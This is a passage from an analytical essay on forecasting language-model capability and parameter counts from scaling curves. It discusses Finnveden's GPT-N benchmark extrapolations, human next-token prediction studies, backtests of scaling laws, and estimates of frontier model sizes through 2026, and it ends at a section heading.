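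The comparison with Cotra's median requires human equivalence on tasks with a horizon of one token, which is not the same as a human-level benchmark score. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden gave reasons why models might reach near-perfect scores before or after they reach that equivalence.

The forecasts might be too early because the benchmarks cover only a small part of what people can do at a glance. Researchers will also replace easy questions with harder ones as models improve, so beating the 2020 versions would not establish human equivalence. The tests were also limited to language, whereas people can recognise images and sounds just as quickly. One could try to correct for this by dividing the parameter count by the fraction of the brain that handles language. If the fraction were a tenth, the full model would be ten times larger. Finnveden doubted that this correction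 was fair, since a model that works only with text could still be transformative, and he had no idea whether quick language processing takes up more of the brain than planning or scientific insight does.

On the other hand, near-perfect scores might come too late. Researchers keep the tests that AI still does badly on and drop the rest, so a benchmark suite can drift towards odd tasks that rarely come up in real work. Networks will not become human-equivalent at everything at once, and some weaknesses will probably remain long after a model is transformative. Enlarging GPT-3 and giving it a few examples in the prompt may also be a poor way to match people at short tasks, and researchers who pursue that goal directly might find a much better method within a few years.

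Overall, Finnveden thought near-perfect scores would somewhat understate how hard it is to reach one-token human equivalence. But he had considered only one way of reaching it, so he thought the resulting parameter count was slightly more likely to be too high than too low.

### Human scores as a noise ceiling

A natural language processing researcher objected in the comments that human scores on many of these benchmarks don't measure human ability. The people who label the data work in an artificial setting, without the context or stakes that would help them interpret an ambiguous question, so they read it differently and disagree about the answer. The human score then marks a noise ceiling, above which a higher score no longer indicates a better model.

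Suppose that 80% of the questions on a yes-or-no test are clear, and that people split evenly on the other 20%. A careful person who answers every clear question correctly will agree with the answer key on half of the rest, and score 90%. A model that understands the clear questions and flips a coin on the others will also score 90%. If the ambiguous questions are the ones that need careful thought, the scores will not reveal that the person thought about them and the model guessed.

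The researcher pointed out that T5, a 2019 Google model, was already at about the human level on the SuperGLUE suite after training on its tasks, but was plainly not transformative. The researcher argued that a model could match people on such tests because the people were unreliable on them too. Better tests would change questions slightly to check whether the model's answers change when they should, or would search for questions that people agree on and the model gets wrong. ANLI was the closest to this among Finnveden's benchmarks, and GPT-3 did very badly on it.

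Finnveden agreed that beating people on every question anyone could devise would be much harder, but he cared about when a model could do the vast majority of economically relevant one-token tasks more cheaply than a person. He thought beating people at everything was the wrong standard because people and AI are built so differently that each would be better at some things for a long time. By the time AI was better at everything, he argued, it would be far better at most things. He gave the example of chess, where computers beat the best players in the 1990s but teams of people and computers went on beating computers alone. Anyone waiting for computers to be superior in every situation would have put the date at least 20 years too late.

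They also disagreed about reliability. Finnveden guessed that because researchers select benchmarks for difficulty, 90% on most of them would correspond to at least 99% in ordinary use. The researcher thought benchmarks were chosen more for convenience than for difficulty, and had seen models with high scores on one well-known benchmark fail within five minutes of casual questioning. Finnveden replied that such models had learned the quirks of a single dataset from many examples. GPT-3 saw at most a hundred or so, so it had much less opportunity to do that.

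Finnveden's reply is convincing about narrow tricks, but it doesn't remove the noise ceiling. A few-shot model can also reach the human score without being able to handle the questions on which people disagree. If the human score is low because the labels are noisy, a fairly small model will reach it, and the estimated parameter count will be too low. If a forecaster instead extends the curve to a maximum that the noisy labels make unattainable, the estimate will be too high.

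### A direct test of predicting the next token

Having people attempt GPT-3's own training task tests one-token ability more directly than few-shot benchmarks do. Shlegeris and colleagues set up a website where 60 people read passages of web text one token at a time and guessed each next token. The site revealed the correct token after each guess.

The players made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text. The smallest model in the comparison, GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, did better than every player. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made over 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

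Language models learn to do more than name the most likely token, so Shlegeris and colleagues also estimated human perplexity. Because nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, 54 people instead saw a passage with two candidates, the true next token and one generated by a small GPT-2 model. They chose from 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, to show how confident they were about which was the true one. The researchers combined many such comparisons to estimate the probability a person would assign to the true token. People also did worse on this measure than GPT-2 with 117 million parameters.

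The perplexity result is weaker, because people's scores depend on how well they express their uncertainty as well as how well they predict. Some players found the scoring confusing, and the estimate is based on only 120 passages. The guessing game is also flawed, because people are not used to text cut into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only the tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. But in an earlier study, 50 people guessing words in a podcast also did worse than GPT-2, with a combined accuracy of 28% compared with 36% for the model. People therefore seem to be worse at this task than quite small models.

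*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also cautions that models may beat people because they store more general knowledge, and may still be poor at planning. Shlegeris and colleagues partly agree about the knowledge, since guessing the next token of a web page can depend on an obscure name or fact. They add that predicting text is very different from writing it, because a writer needs to find one sensible way to continue, while a predictor has to weigh all the ways any author might have continued.

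This result counts against inferring Cotra's median from benchmarks. If the parameter count is the same at every horizon, as Cotra assumed, and 125 million parameters are enough for next-token prediction, then 125 million should be enough for all tasks, given sufficient data. Cotra's median is more than two million times that number, and the bottom of her 80% interval is 2,400 times that number. GPT-3 was 1,400 times larger than a 125-million-parameter model and could not do most people's jobs.

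One response is that longer tasks need more parameters, but then a benchmark of short questions cannot stand in for them. The other is that next-token prediction is the wrong short task, because people's lives don't train them to do it. The second response is more natural and fits Finnveden's interest in economically relevant tasks, but it makes the parameter count depend on which short tasks one picks, and the framework has no rule for picking them.

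The contest also helps explain why the Direct Approach gives such large numbers. People write easily but are poor at predicting what others will write. The Direct Approach requires the model to predict human text almost perfectly, which no person comes close to doing.

The different targets give these parameter counts:

| Target | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Guess the next token as well as a person (Shlegeris and colleagues) | At most 1.25×10^8 |
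| Loss of 2.48 nats per word (Hestness and colleagues) | 2.4×10^10 |
| Loss of 0.70 bits per character (Hestness and colleagues) | 1.5×10^11 |
| 90% on Finnveden's benchmarks, Chinchilla rule of thumb | 2×10^12 |
| 90% on Finnveden's benchmarks, Kaplan's law | 7×10^13 |
| Indistinguishable for 5,600 tokens (Barnett and Besiroglu) | 8×10^13 |
| Indistinguishable for 21,000 tokens (Barnett and Besiroglu) | 4×10^15 |

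The table's estimates span seven and a half orders of magnitude, more than the six and a half of Cotra's 80% interval. Different scaling laws account for part of that spread, but the last two rows use the same law and inputs and differ only in the length of the text. Some estimates fall near Cotra's median, but other defensible choices would have put them elsewhere.

### From exams to paid work

A more demanding standard is whether a client would pay for the result. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video production, game development and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, who supplied the original brief, the input files and the work they had delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took over 100 hours.

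An AI agent gets the same brief and files. Trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The evaluators therefore judge each project as a whole, and agree with each other more than 94% of the time.

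In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By then AI scored near the maximum on many tests of academic knowledge, including some at the limits of human expertise, and another study had found that models nearly matched humans on isolated professional tasks such as writing and web research. The NLP researcher had expected roughly this order, with near-perfect exam scores coming well before the ability to complete an ordinary paid project.

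The gap has since narrowed quickly. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reported that the best score was 16.1% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists its score as 41.3% at a high effort setting, while the other models with a result scored between 17.9% and 21.3%. It also scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions.

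Not all of this improvement came from the models. In the July round, one agent did the work while another played the client, opening the files and returning them with complaints until it accepted them or the budget ran out. The leading model also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. A parameter count can't capture these gains, so the index is hard to use as a target for a scaling curve, even though it is closer to what forecasters care about.

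The freelancer's own work is the standard, so the human score is 100% by definition, but a second freelancer given the same brief would presumably fall short on some projects. A model could therefore match a typical freelancer before it reached 100%. A model that did reach 100% could still fall short of a human, because the index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or waiting for results, and these are among the harder parts of many jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of general AI capability.

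## How well the curves predicted later models

Finnveden fitted his 2020 curves to the eight GPT-3 models, so any larger language model released since then can be used to test them. He did this in 2022 and 2023, and both times the average score was close to the curve. Other researchers have backtested similar curves by fitting them only to smaller or older models and checking the predictions against larger or newer ones. Most of these tests extrapolate over one or two orders of magnitude of compute, whereas the 2020 forecast extrapolated over five or six.

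### PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4

Google trained PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens, using about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, eight times GPT-3's training compute. Finnveden added PaLM's scores to his graph without refitting the curves, and in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* he called the average "amusingly right-on-trend".

Results varied more by category. PaLM scored above the curve on SuperGLUE and matched it on reading and common-sense reasoning. It scored below the curve on completing passages, working out whom a pronoun refers to, and answering factual questions. On ANLI, only the full-sized GPT-3 had begun to improve. PaLM scored much higher, which is consistent with the steep middle of a sigmoid.

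PaLM was a fairly easy test because Google had split the compute between parameters and data much as Kaplan's team recommended, which made PaLM close to a bigger GPT-3. Finnveden also thought two years of better training methods should have put PaLM above the curve, so its average performance, which fell on the curve, looked slightly disappointing.

PaLM's placement on the graph may introduce an error in the other direction. Google did not report PaLM's loss, so Finnveden estimated its position from its size and amount of training data, using Kaplan's law. GPT-3's position came from its measured loss, which was slightly worse than the law predicts. If PaLM's loss was also worse than the law predicts, PaLM belongs further to the left, and its scores were better than the curve predicted.

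The compute figures for the 2023 comparison were less certain because Google had not disclosed PaLM-2's size. Finnveden relied on a press leak of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, which he thought was equivalent to a compute-optimal training run of between 3.9×10^24 and 1.4×10^25 FLOP. PaLM-2's average was slightly above the curve at the low estimate and slightly below it at the high one. The categories above the curve were the same as before, as were those below it.

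For GPT-4, Finnveden used Epoch's estimate of 2×10^25 FLOP, about 63 times GPT-3's compute, and assumed OpenAI had used it optimally. OpenAI had published scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks in his graph. GPT-4 did better than expected on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, and about as expected on HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday events. It did worse than expected on WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, and on DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic. The average was again on the curve, though Finnveden had expected better methods and fine-tuning to raise it above the curve.

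Three averages close to the curve are decent evidence that scores kept rising with compute at about the expected rate, but they are little help in determining the curve's shape near the top. On the illustrative sigmoid used earlier, which has GPT-3 at 50% and reaches 90% after 4.5 orders of magnitude, a model with GPT-4's compute would score 71%. A straight line with the same initial slope gives 72%. Four benchmarks and an estimated compute figure are not enough to distinguish the two, yet the line reaches 90% with less than a tenth of the compute the sigmoid requires.

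The comparisons also test compute rather than parameters. Under the published Chinchilla formula, a model with about 35 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens would match PaLM's loss with a fifteenth of the parameters and just over a quarter of the compute. PaLM's scores could therefore agree with the curve even though its 540 billion parameters were far more than those scores required.

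### A forecast made a month before GPT-4

In February 2023 another forecaster published a prediction of GPT-4's score on MMLU, a test made up of exam-style questions. He estimated GPT-4's training compute, used a scaling law to convert this to a loss, and read the score off a straight line fitted to the losses and MMLU scores of earlier models. He predicted 79.4%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. GPT-3 had scored 43.9%, and the record at the time of the forecast was 75.2%.

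The forecaster described this as an error of about 8%. A reader objected that the share of wrong answers was a fairer measure when scores are near the maximum. By that measure, the prediction was 20.6% wrong answers instead of 13.6%, or about 50% too many. The reader's measure is more useful here because forecasting near-perfect scores requires predicting the last few errors.

Much of the error came from the compute estimate. The forecaster assumed 5.6×10^24 FLOP, but Epoch later estimated 2.2×10^25, about four times as much. He predicted a loss of 1.87, and the actual score of 86.4% corresponds to a loss of about 1.85 on his line. By the Chinchilla formula, four times the compute should have lowered the loss to about 1.84, which corresponds to a score of around 91%. The losses are rounded, so this is very approximate, but with Epoch's figure the method would probably have predicted a score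 that was too high rather than too low.

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's parameter count. The forecaster guessed 300 to 500 billion based on the model's score, but the guess depends on the assumed number of training tokens.

### The last stretch to the ceiling

In 2023 Finnveden read his curves as predicting that models would average 90% with about one order of magnitude more compute than the best models of the time, and 95% with about three orders of magnitude more. Checking this would require recent scores on the original benchmarks, but developers have mostly switched to harder ones.

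GPT-4 was below the curve on WinoGrande in 2023. In late 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues wrote in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that o1 and o3, OpenAI's first reasoning models, would probably get almost everything on it right. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that the compute for large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, it would have grown about fourfold in the year and a half between GPT-4 and o1, which is well short of one order of magnitude, let alone three.

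Models probably made the final gains on this test with less pretraining compute than the sigmoid implied. The evidence is thin because it is a judgement about one benchmark. Reasoning models also learn to work through problems step by step before answering, so o1 can't be treated as just another point on a curve drawn through GPT-3.

Ho and colleagues measured the effect of this change across many benchmarks. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using the formula:

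score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The formula does not include compute or dates, so it does not depend on any assumption about how fast models improve.

Extending the trend in the best models' capability from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Ho and colleagues chose that date as a worst case because it was just before reasoning models arrived, and all the models that later set new highs were reasoning models. The best models' capability rose by 0.35 units a year until spring 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. The trend held up fairly well through a change of method, which is encouraging for one-year forecasts, but a doubled rate would make a five-year forecast badly wrong.

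### Backtests one and two orders of magnitude ahead

Owen's study for Epoch AI backtested curves much like Finnveden's on BIG-Bench and MMLU. He used a scaling law to convert each model's size and data into an equivalent amount of optimally allocated compute, then fitted a sigmoid to the weaker models' scores and used it to predict the stronger models' scores. Predictions across one order of magnitude of compute were off by an average of 6 percentage points. The error grew over larger gaps in compute, and the method worked poorly when all the models in the fit scored near chance.

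A six-point error in a predicted score is small, but it implies a large error in the compute needed to reach that score. If the illustrative sigmoid predicts 90% for some amount of compute and the model scores 84%, reaching 90% would take about 1.1 orders of magnitude more compute. If the model scores 96%, it could have reached 90% with about 2.0 orders of magnitude less. Under Kaplan's law, reaching 90% would take 4 times as many parameters as predicted in the first case and one-fourteenth as many in the second.

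Owen put the human level on BIG-Bench at 80%. He also forecast that models would pass it at around 6×10^25 FLOP, with about a 90% chance that they would do so by 5×10^26 FLOP. Finnveden's revised curve reached 90% on a different set of tests at 5×10^26 FLOP.

Single tasks were harder to predict than averages. Owen's method predicted more than half of the BIG-Bench tasks to within 10%, but was far off on some of the others, particularly multiple-choice ones. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) gives a similar picture for a single model as its training continues. Its researchers fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps and predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times further on:

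| Benchmark | Error of the fit to loss | Error of the fit to compute | Error of the task-specific fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 9.4 points | 10.5 points | 0.3 points |
| BoolQ | 11.1 points | 3.4 points | 3.7 points |
| SocialIQA | 1.1 points | 2.5 points | 1.6 points |
| WinoGrande | 7.8 points | 1.8 points | 1.0 point |

On HellaSwag, all the fits had followed the early data closely, so a forecaster using only those points would have had no warning of later errors. The last column uses a measure based on expert solutions to the specific task, whereas loss and compute are the same for every task. Finnveden's method shares the first column's weakness because it predicts every benchmark from one general loss.

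His method also has two stages, from compute to loss and from loss to score, and the errors in each can compound. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, compared this approach with fitting scores directly to compute. They tested 12 benchmarks, several of which are also in the GPT-3 paper, such as TriviaQA and HellaSwag. The direct formula was:

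−log(score) = A ÷ C^α

C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Multiple-choice scores are first rescaled so that random guessing scores zero. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curves to models trained with up to 6×10^21 FLOP, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The direct formula's predictions were off by 2.0% of the score on average, and the two-stage predictions by 6.4% to 6.7%.

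Both types of curve fitted the smaller models well, so the direct formula's advantage became clear only when they were extrapolated. The formula also approaches the ceiling more slowly than a sigmoid. If it has the same score and slope as the illustrative sigmoid at GPT-3's compute, it reaches 90% after 5.4 more orders of magnitude of compute instead of 4.5. Under Kaplan's law, that would mean three times as many parameters.

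Performance on questions that require a written answer may be even harder to extrapolate. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from the open Pythia family, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on school and competition mathematics problems. Pythia's developers had released versions of each model saved during training, so the data covered about five orders of magnitude of compute. Schaeffer and colleagues used the formula above with an added constant for errors that scale cannot remove.

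The researchers then left the larger models out of the fit and tried to predict the largest one. With one or a hundred attempts per problem, the forecasts were reliable only if the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target. With 10,000 attempts, it had to include models within about one and a half orders of magnitude. Even then, the error was about 10% of the logarithm of the success rate. For a model that solves 5% of problems, the prediction would fall somewhere between 3.7% and 6.7%.

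One of Schaeffer and colleagues' methods was stable over a much longer range. It relates the success rate to the probability that a model assigns to a correct written solution, and its constants hardly changed even when they left out all models within five orders of magnitude of the target. But its predictions were no more accurate overall. To use the method on a model that does not exist yet, a forecaster would first have to predict the probability that the model would assign to those solutions.

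The longest successful extrapolation of this kind is probably OpenAI's. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on the programming test HumanEval from models with as little as a thousandth of its compute, although performance on individual problems did not always improve with scale. Unlike Finnveden, OpenAI knew GPT-4's compute and could train a series of smaller models to make the forecast.

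### Why some scores leave the curve

Scores on individual benchmarks often don't follow a simple trend. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, were too noisy to follow, showed no trend, or suddenly jumped.

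This figure is a somewhat unfair measure of Finnveden's approach. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if performance followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, and they classed sigmoid-like jumps as failures because such jumps are difficult to extrapolate. Finnveden's sigmoids can at least describe a jump afterwards. He also averaged many benchmarks, which cancels some of the irregularities.

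The trend depends on the details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another that had used some of the same training text. The studies differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. The text used to measure the loss also matters. When Lourie and colleagues measured it on computer code instead of web pages, the ranking of two training datasets reversed on one benchmark.

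Loss therefore works best as a stand-in for ability when all the models learn from the same data. That was true of the eight GPT-3 models but not of PaLM or GPT-4. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on this condition in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They expect models trained on the same data with equal loss to have similar abilities, whatever their size or design, but this correspondence breaks down when the data changes.

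The loss is also hard to extrapolate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and successfully predicted the loss of one with 268 million, about eight times the size of the largest model in the fit. This worked only when they tried around 256 combinations of training settings at each size. With four combinations, they could not see a scaling law, because small models are very sensitive to these settings.

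Predictions for much larger models were unreliable because they depended on the irreducible loss, and fits to separate samples of the same experiments gave very different values for it even though they agreed near the data. One experiment compared two ways of arranging a network's normalisation layers, which keep its internal numbers in a stable range. One design performed better at every size trained. The fitted curves predicted that the other would eventually overtake it if each design had its own irreducible loss, but not if both had the same one. Finnveden's forecast involved models 700 to 2,800 times the size of GPT-3, a much larger extrapolation than the factor of eight that worked here.

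### Sigmoids and broken power laws

A reader of Finnveden's 2023 update told him that sigmoids do not extrapolate neural networks' performance accurately, and that he should use a broken neural scaling law instead. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed this formula, which joins several power laws smoothly end to end. With a single join, or break, it is:

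y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x ÷ d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f)

Here y is a measure of performance such as the error rate, and x is the quantity being scaled, such as compute. The constant a is the best achievable value of y, and b sets the height of the curve. On logarithmic axes, y − a falls with a slope of c₀ before the break and c₀ + c₁ after it. The break is at x = d, and f determines how gradual it is.

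An ordinary power law always bends the same way and never changes direction, so it can't fit scores that stay at chance and then rise sharply, as GPT-3's did on arithmetic, or errors that rise for a while before falling again. A broken power law can fit both patterns. A sigmoid can fit the first, but a broken power law need not be symmetrical, so it can approach the ceiling faster or slower than it rose from chance.

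Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough breaks, so a good fit alone is not evidence for it, and it has to be tested on extrapolation. They compared it with four simpler formulas on a set of tests from *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022). It gave the best predictions on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks.

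The closest rival to Finnveden's sigmoid in that comparison was a formula that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had designed themselves:

(error − lowest error) ÷ (chance error − error)^α = β × x^c

When α is 1, this formula is a sigmoid on a logarithmic axis, and when α is 0 it is a power law with a floor. It gave the best predictions on 14% of the image tasks and none of the language tasks. This is evidence against sigmoids, but only for short extrapolations. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had held out only the upper half of each curve, so the predictions went at most twice as far as the data used for fitting. The longest extrapolation that Caballero and colleagues highlight for image tasks is a little over one order of magnitude.

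Broken power laws have not had a consistent advantage since. When Krajewski and colleagues compared one with their direct formula, each did better on six of the 12 benchmarks, and the direct formula had a slightly smaller average error.

Finnveden replied that his data were too noisy for a broken power law. As he understood it, the method essentially extends a straight line from the last segment of the data, and his last few points were too scattered for that. As a compromise, he suggested treating the upper half of the sigmoid as a separate power law and fitting it only to models that scored above about 50%. This would mean that how fast models rise above chance can't be used to predict how fast they approach the maximum, which he found plausible.

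His objection is a good one. A broken power law with one break has six constants, compared with two for his sigmoid, and in 2020 he had only eight models. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues showed that even with fewer constants, a close fit can leave predictions uncertain. For one image classifier, power laws with exponents anywhere from −0.24 to −0.40 matched the data almost equally well. The best fit had an exponent of −0.24, but the best predictions came from −0.40. Over five orders of magnitude, an exponent of −0.24 leaves 6% of the reducible error, while −0.40 leaves 1%. With any formula, data from before a break can't show where the break will occur.

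The position of the 90% point depends on the assumption that the sigmoid is symmetric. The objection means that the data could not correct this assumption, so it does not show that the sigmoid is right.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple formula suits every task. The researchers trained a neural network to continue the accuracy curves of other models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0%, compared with 3.6% for S-shaped scaling laws. This method helps forecast the next stage of a training run, but it offers little help with the 2020 forecast because it learns from existing curves and has no examples of models several orders of magnitude larger.

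### Predicting from other abilities and from dates

Another approach predicts a model's performance from its scores on other tests instead of from compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected standard benchmark results for 77 models from 21 families, most of them trained by other organisations. Three combinations of scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models, and one of these, a general measure, accounted for nearly 80%. Within each family, this measure rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but the same compute produced higher values in some families than in others.

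Ruan and colleagues then used these measures to predict harder abilities. With data only from models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. This is some evidence that scores on short questions help predict performance on longer tasks. Averages are also easier to predict than single benchmarks because an average is close to the general measure.

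The method needs a model's scores on the simple benchmarks to predict its other scores, so it cannot forecast a model that does not exist. It also does not give a parameter count, because models trained with very different amounts of compute can have the same abilities.

Pimpale and colleagues tried to avoid the first problem by predicting the general measure from a model's release date or its compute. They backtested six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, using only the best models of each period. Predicting the general measure from release date, and then benchmark scores from that measure, gave a typical error of 8 points. Starting from compute instead gave 10 or 11 points, and predicting scores directly from compute gave 12. The differences are small and the data are limited, but release date has the advantage of also reflecting improvements in training methods.

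They also found that the same model can get very different scores with different tools. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% with their simple set of tools and 62% with the best public one. This 29-point difference, with no change in parameter count, is several times the typical error of the forecasts, so a curve that mixes test set-ups can easily go wrong for reasons unrelated to scale.

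### Set against the 2020 forecast

The tests cover distances that fall well short of the original extrapolation:

| Extrapolation | Distance in training compute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues, 12 benchmarks | Up to 0.8 orders of magnitude | Average error of 2% directly, 6% to 7% through loss |
| Finnveden's curves and PaLM | 0.9 | Average on the curve, categories on both sides |
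| Epoch AI, BIG-Bench and MMLU | 1 | Average error of 6 points |
| *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, HellaSwag | 1.3 | Errors of 9 to 11 points from loss or compute |
| Finnveden's curves and GPT-4 | 1.8 | Average on the curve, four benchmarks only |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, mathematics | About 2 | Unreliable beyond this |
| OpenAI, HumanEval | 3 | Successful, with closely controlled training |
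| Finnveden's forecast of near-optimal scores | 5 to 6 | Not tested at this distance |

GPT-4 covered about a third of the distance in the last row. The errors in the other rows grow with distance, and there is no record of how large they become after five orders of magnitude. The tests on mathematics suggest that the fitted constants become unreliable long before that.

However, Finnveden's revised curve reaches 90% at 5×10^26 FLOP, which is 1,600 times GPT-3's compute but only 25 times GPT-4's. A curve refitted with GPT-4 has to extend 1.4 orders of magnitude to reach that point, about as far as the backtests support. Reaching 95% would mean extending it about three orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4. In these tests, only OpenAI's HumanEval forecast succeeded at that distance, and it did not cover scores just below the ceiling.

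## Why the parameters needed for a given score have fallen

The largest training runs have already passed the compute at which Finnveden's revised curve reaches 90%. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, puts the training compute of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at about 9.4×10^26 FLOP. That is nearly twice the compute at 90% and some 3,000 times GPT-3's. Under the scaling law Finnveden used in 2020, the best model for that much compute would have about 17 trillion parameters. The leading open-weight models of 2026 have 1 to 3 trillion and use only a few per cent of them for any one token.

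The Chinchilla law explains part of this difference. Much of the rest comes from changes in how developers build and train models, which neither 2020 estimate accounted for.

### Frontier sizes since GPT-3

OpenAI never published GPT-4's size, but Erdil (2024) estimated in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that it had 1.8 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. If growth had continued at that rate, the best models at the end of 2024 would have had close to 10 trillion. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

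Erdil inferred these sizes from speed and price, because a larger model is slower and more expensive to run. GPT-4o produced 100 to 150 tokens a second and cost $10 per million output tokens, while the original GPT-4 cost $60. He concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, though the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Prices also depend on profit margins, but the open-weight models of the time support his conclusion. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion, both did better overall on benchmarks than the original GPT-4.

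Very large models did not do well in 2025 either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the disappointment with GPT-4.5, a large model OpenAI released that February. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

Parameter counts have since started growing again. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes an open-weight model with 1 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A year later its successor, Kimi K3, had 2.8 trillion, and Kimi (2026) called it the first open model to reach that size. Constantin (2026), in *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it*, reported that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, was building one with 2.7 trillion. According to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), Elon Musk has said that Grok 5 will have 6 trillion parameters,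 double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, and that a model with 10 trillion was in training in April 2026. Grok 5 had not appeared by early December.

For other closed models there are only estimates of size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, based these on how well a model answers questions about obscure facts, such as the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Across 93 open-weight models, the score rose by about 16 percentage points with every tenfold increase in parameters. Li used a line fitted to these results to convert closed models' scores into sizes. In a test on open models, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the actual size. Above 1 trillion parameters, however, the line is based on only two models.

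| Model | Year | Parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | Published |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | Published |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | Estimate |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 200 billion | Estimate from price and speed |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 405 billion | Published |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion active) | Published |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 3 trillion | Implied by Musk's figure for Grok 5 |
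| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2.0 trillion (0.6 to 6.3) | Estimate from factual knowledge |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 4.7 trillion (1.5 to 15.1) | Estimate from factual knowledge |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 3.5 trillion (1.1 to 11.2) | Estimate from factual knowledge |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion active) | Published |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 1 trillion (49 billion active) | Published |

Estimates for closed models can differ widely. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* estimated from the memory capacity of the servers OpenAI was probably using that GPT-5 has 300 to 900 billion parameters, well below Li's central figure. Li's estimate of 2.0 trillion for Grok 4 is reasonably close to Musk's 3 trillion. His method also underestimates models that often decline to answer. It gives Claude Opus 4.8 only about 236 billion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for Opus 4.6, and Li attributes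 the drop to refusals. The only figure for GPT-6 Astra is a rumoured 10 trillion, which 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* passed on before the release.

The recent growth in parameter counts is slower than the earlier growth. GPT-4 came less than three years after GPT-3 and was ten times its size. More than three years after GPT-4, Kimi K3 is only about 1.6 times GPT-4's estimated size, and even at its rumoured size Astra would be less than six times as large as GPT-4. In April 2026 the research firm Omdia estimated that frontier parameter counts had grown just 5% a year since 2021, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026). That estimate predates Kimi K3, and the rate depends heavily on which models one starts from. Between GPT-3 and Kimi K2, growth averaged about 40% a year.

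The number of parameters used per token has not grown among open models. GPT-3 used all 175 billion of its parameters for every token, and Kimi K3 uses 104 billion per token.

### More text, and better text

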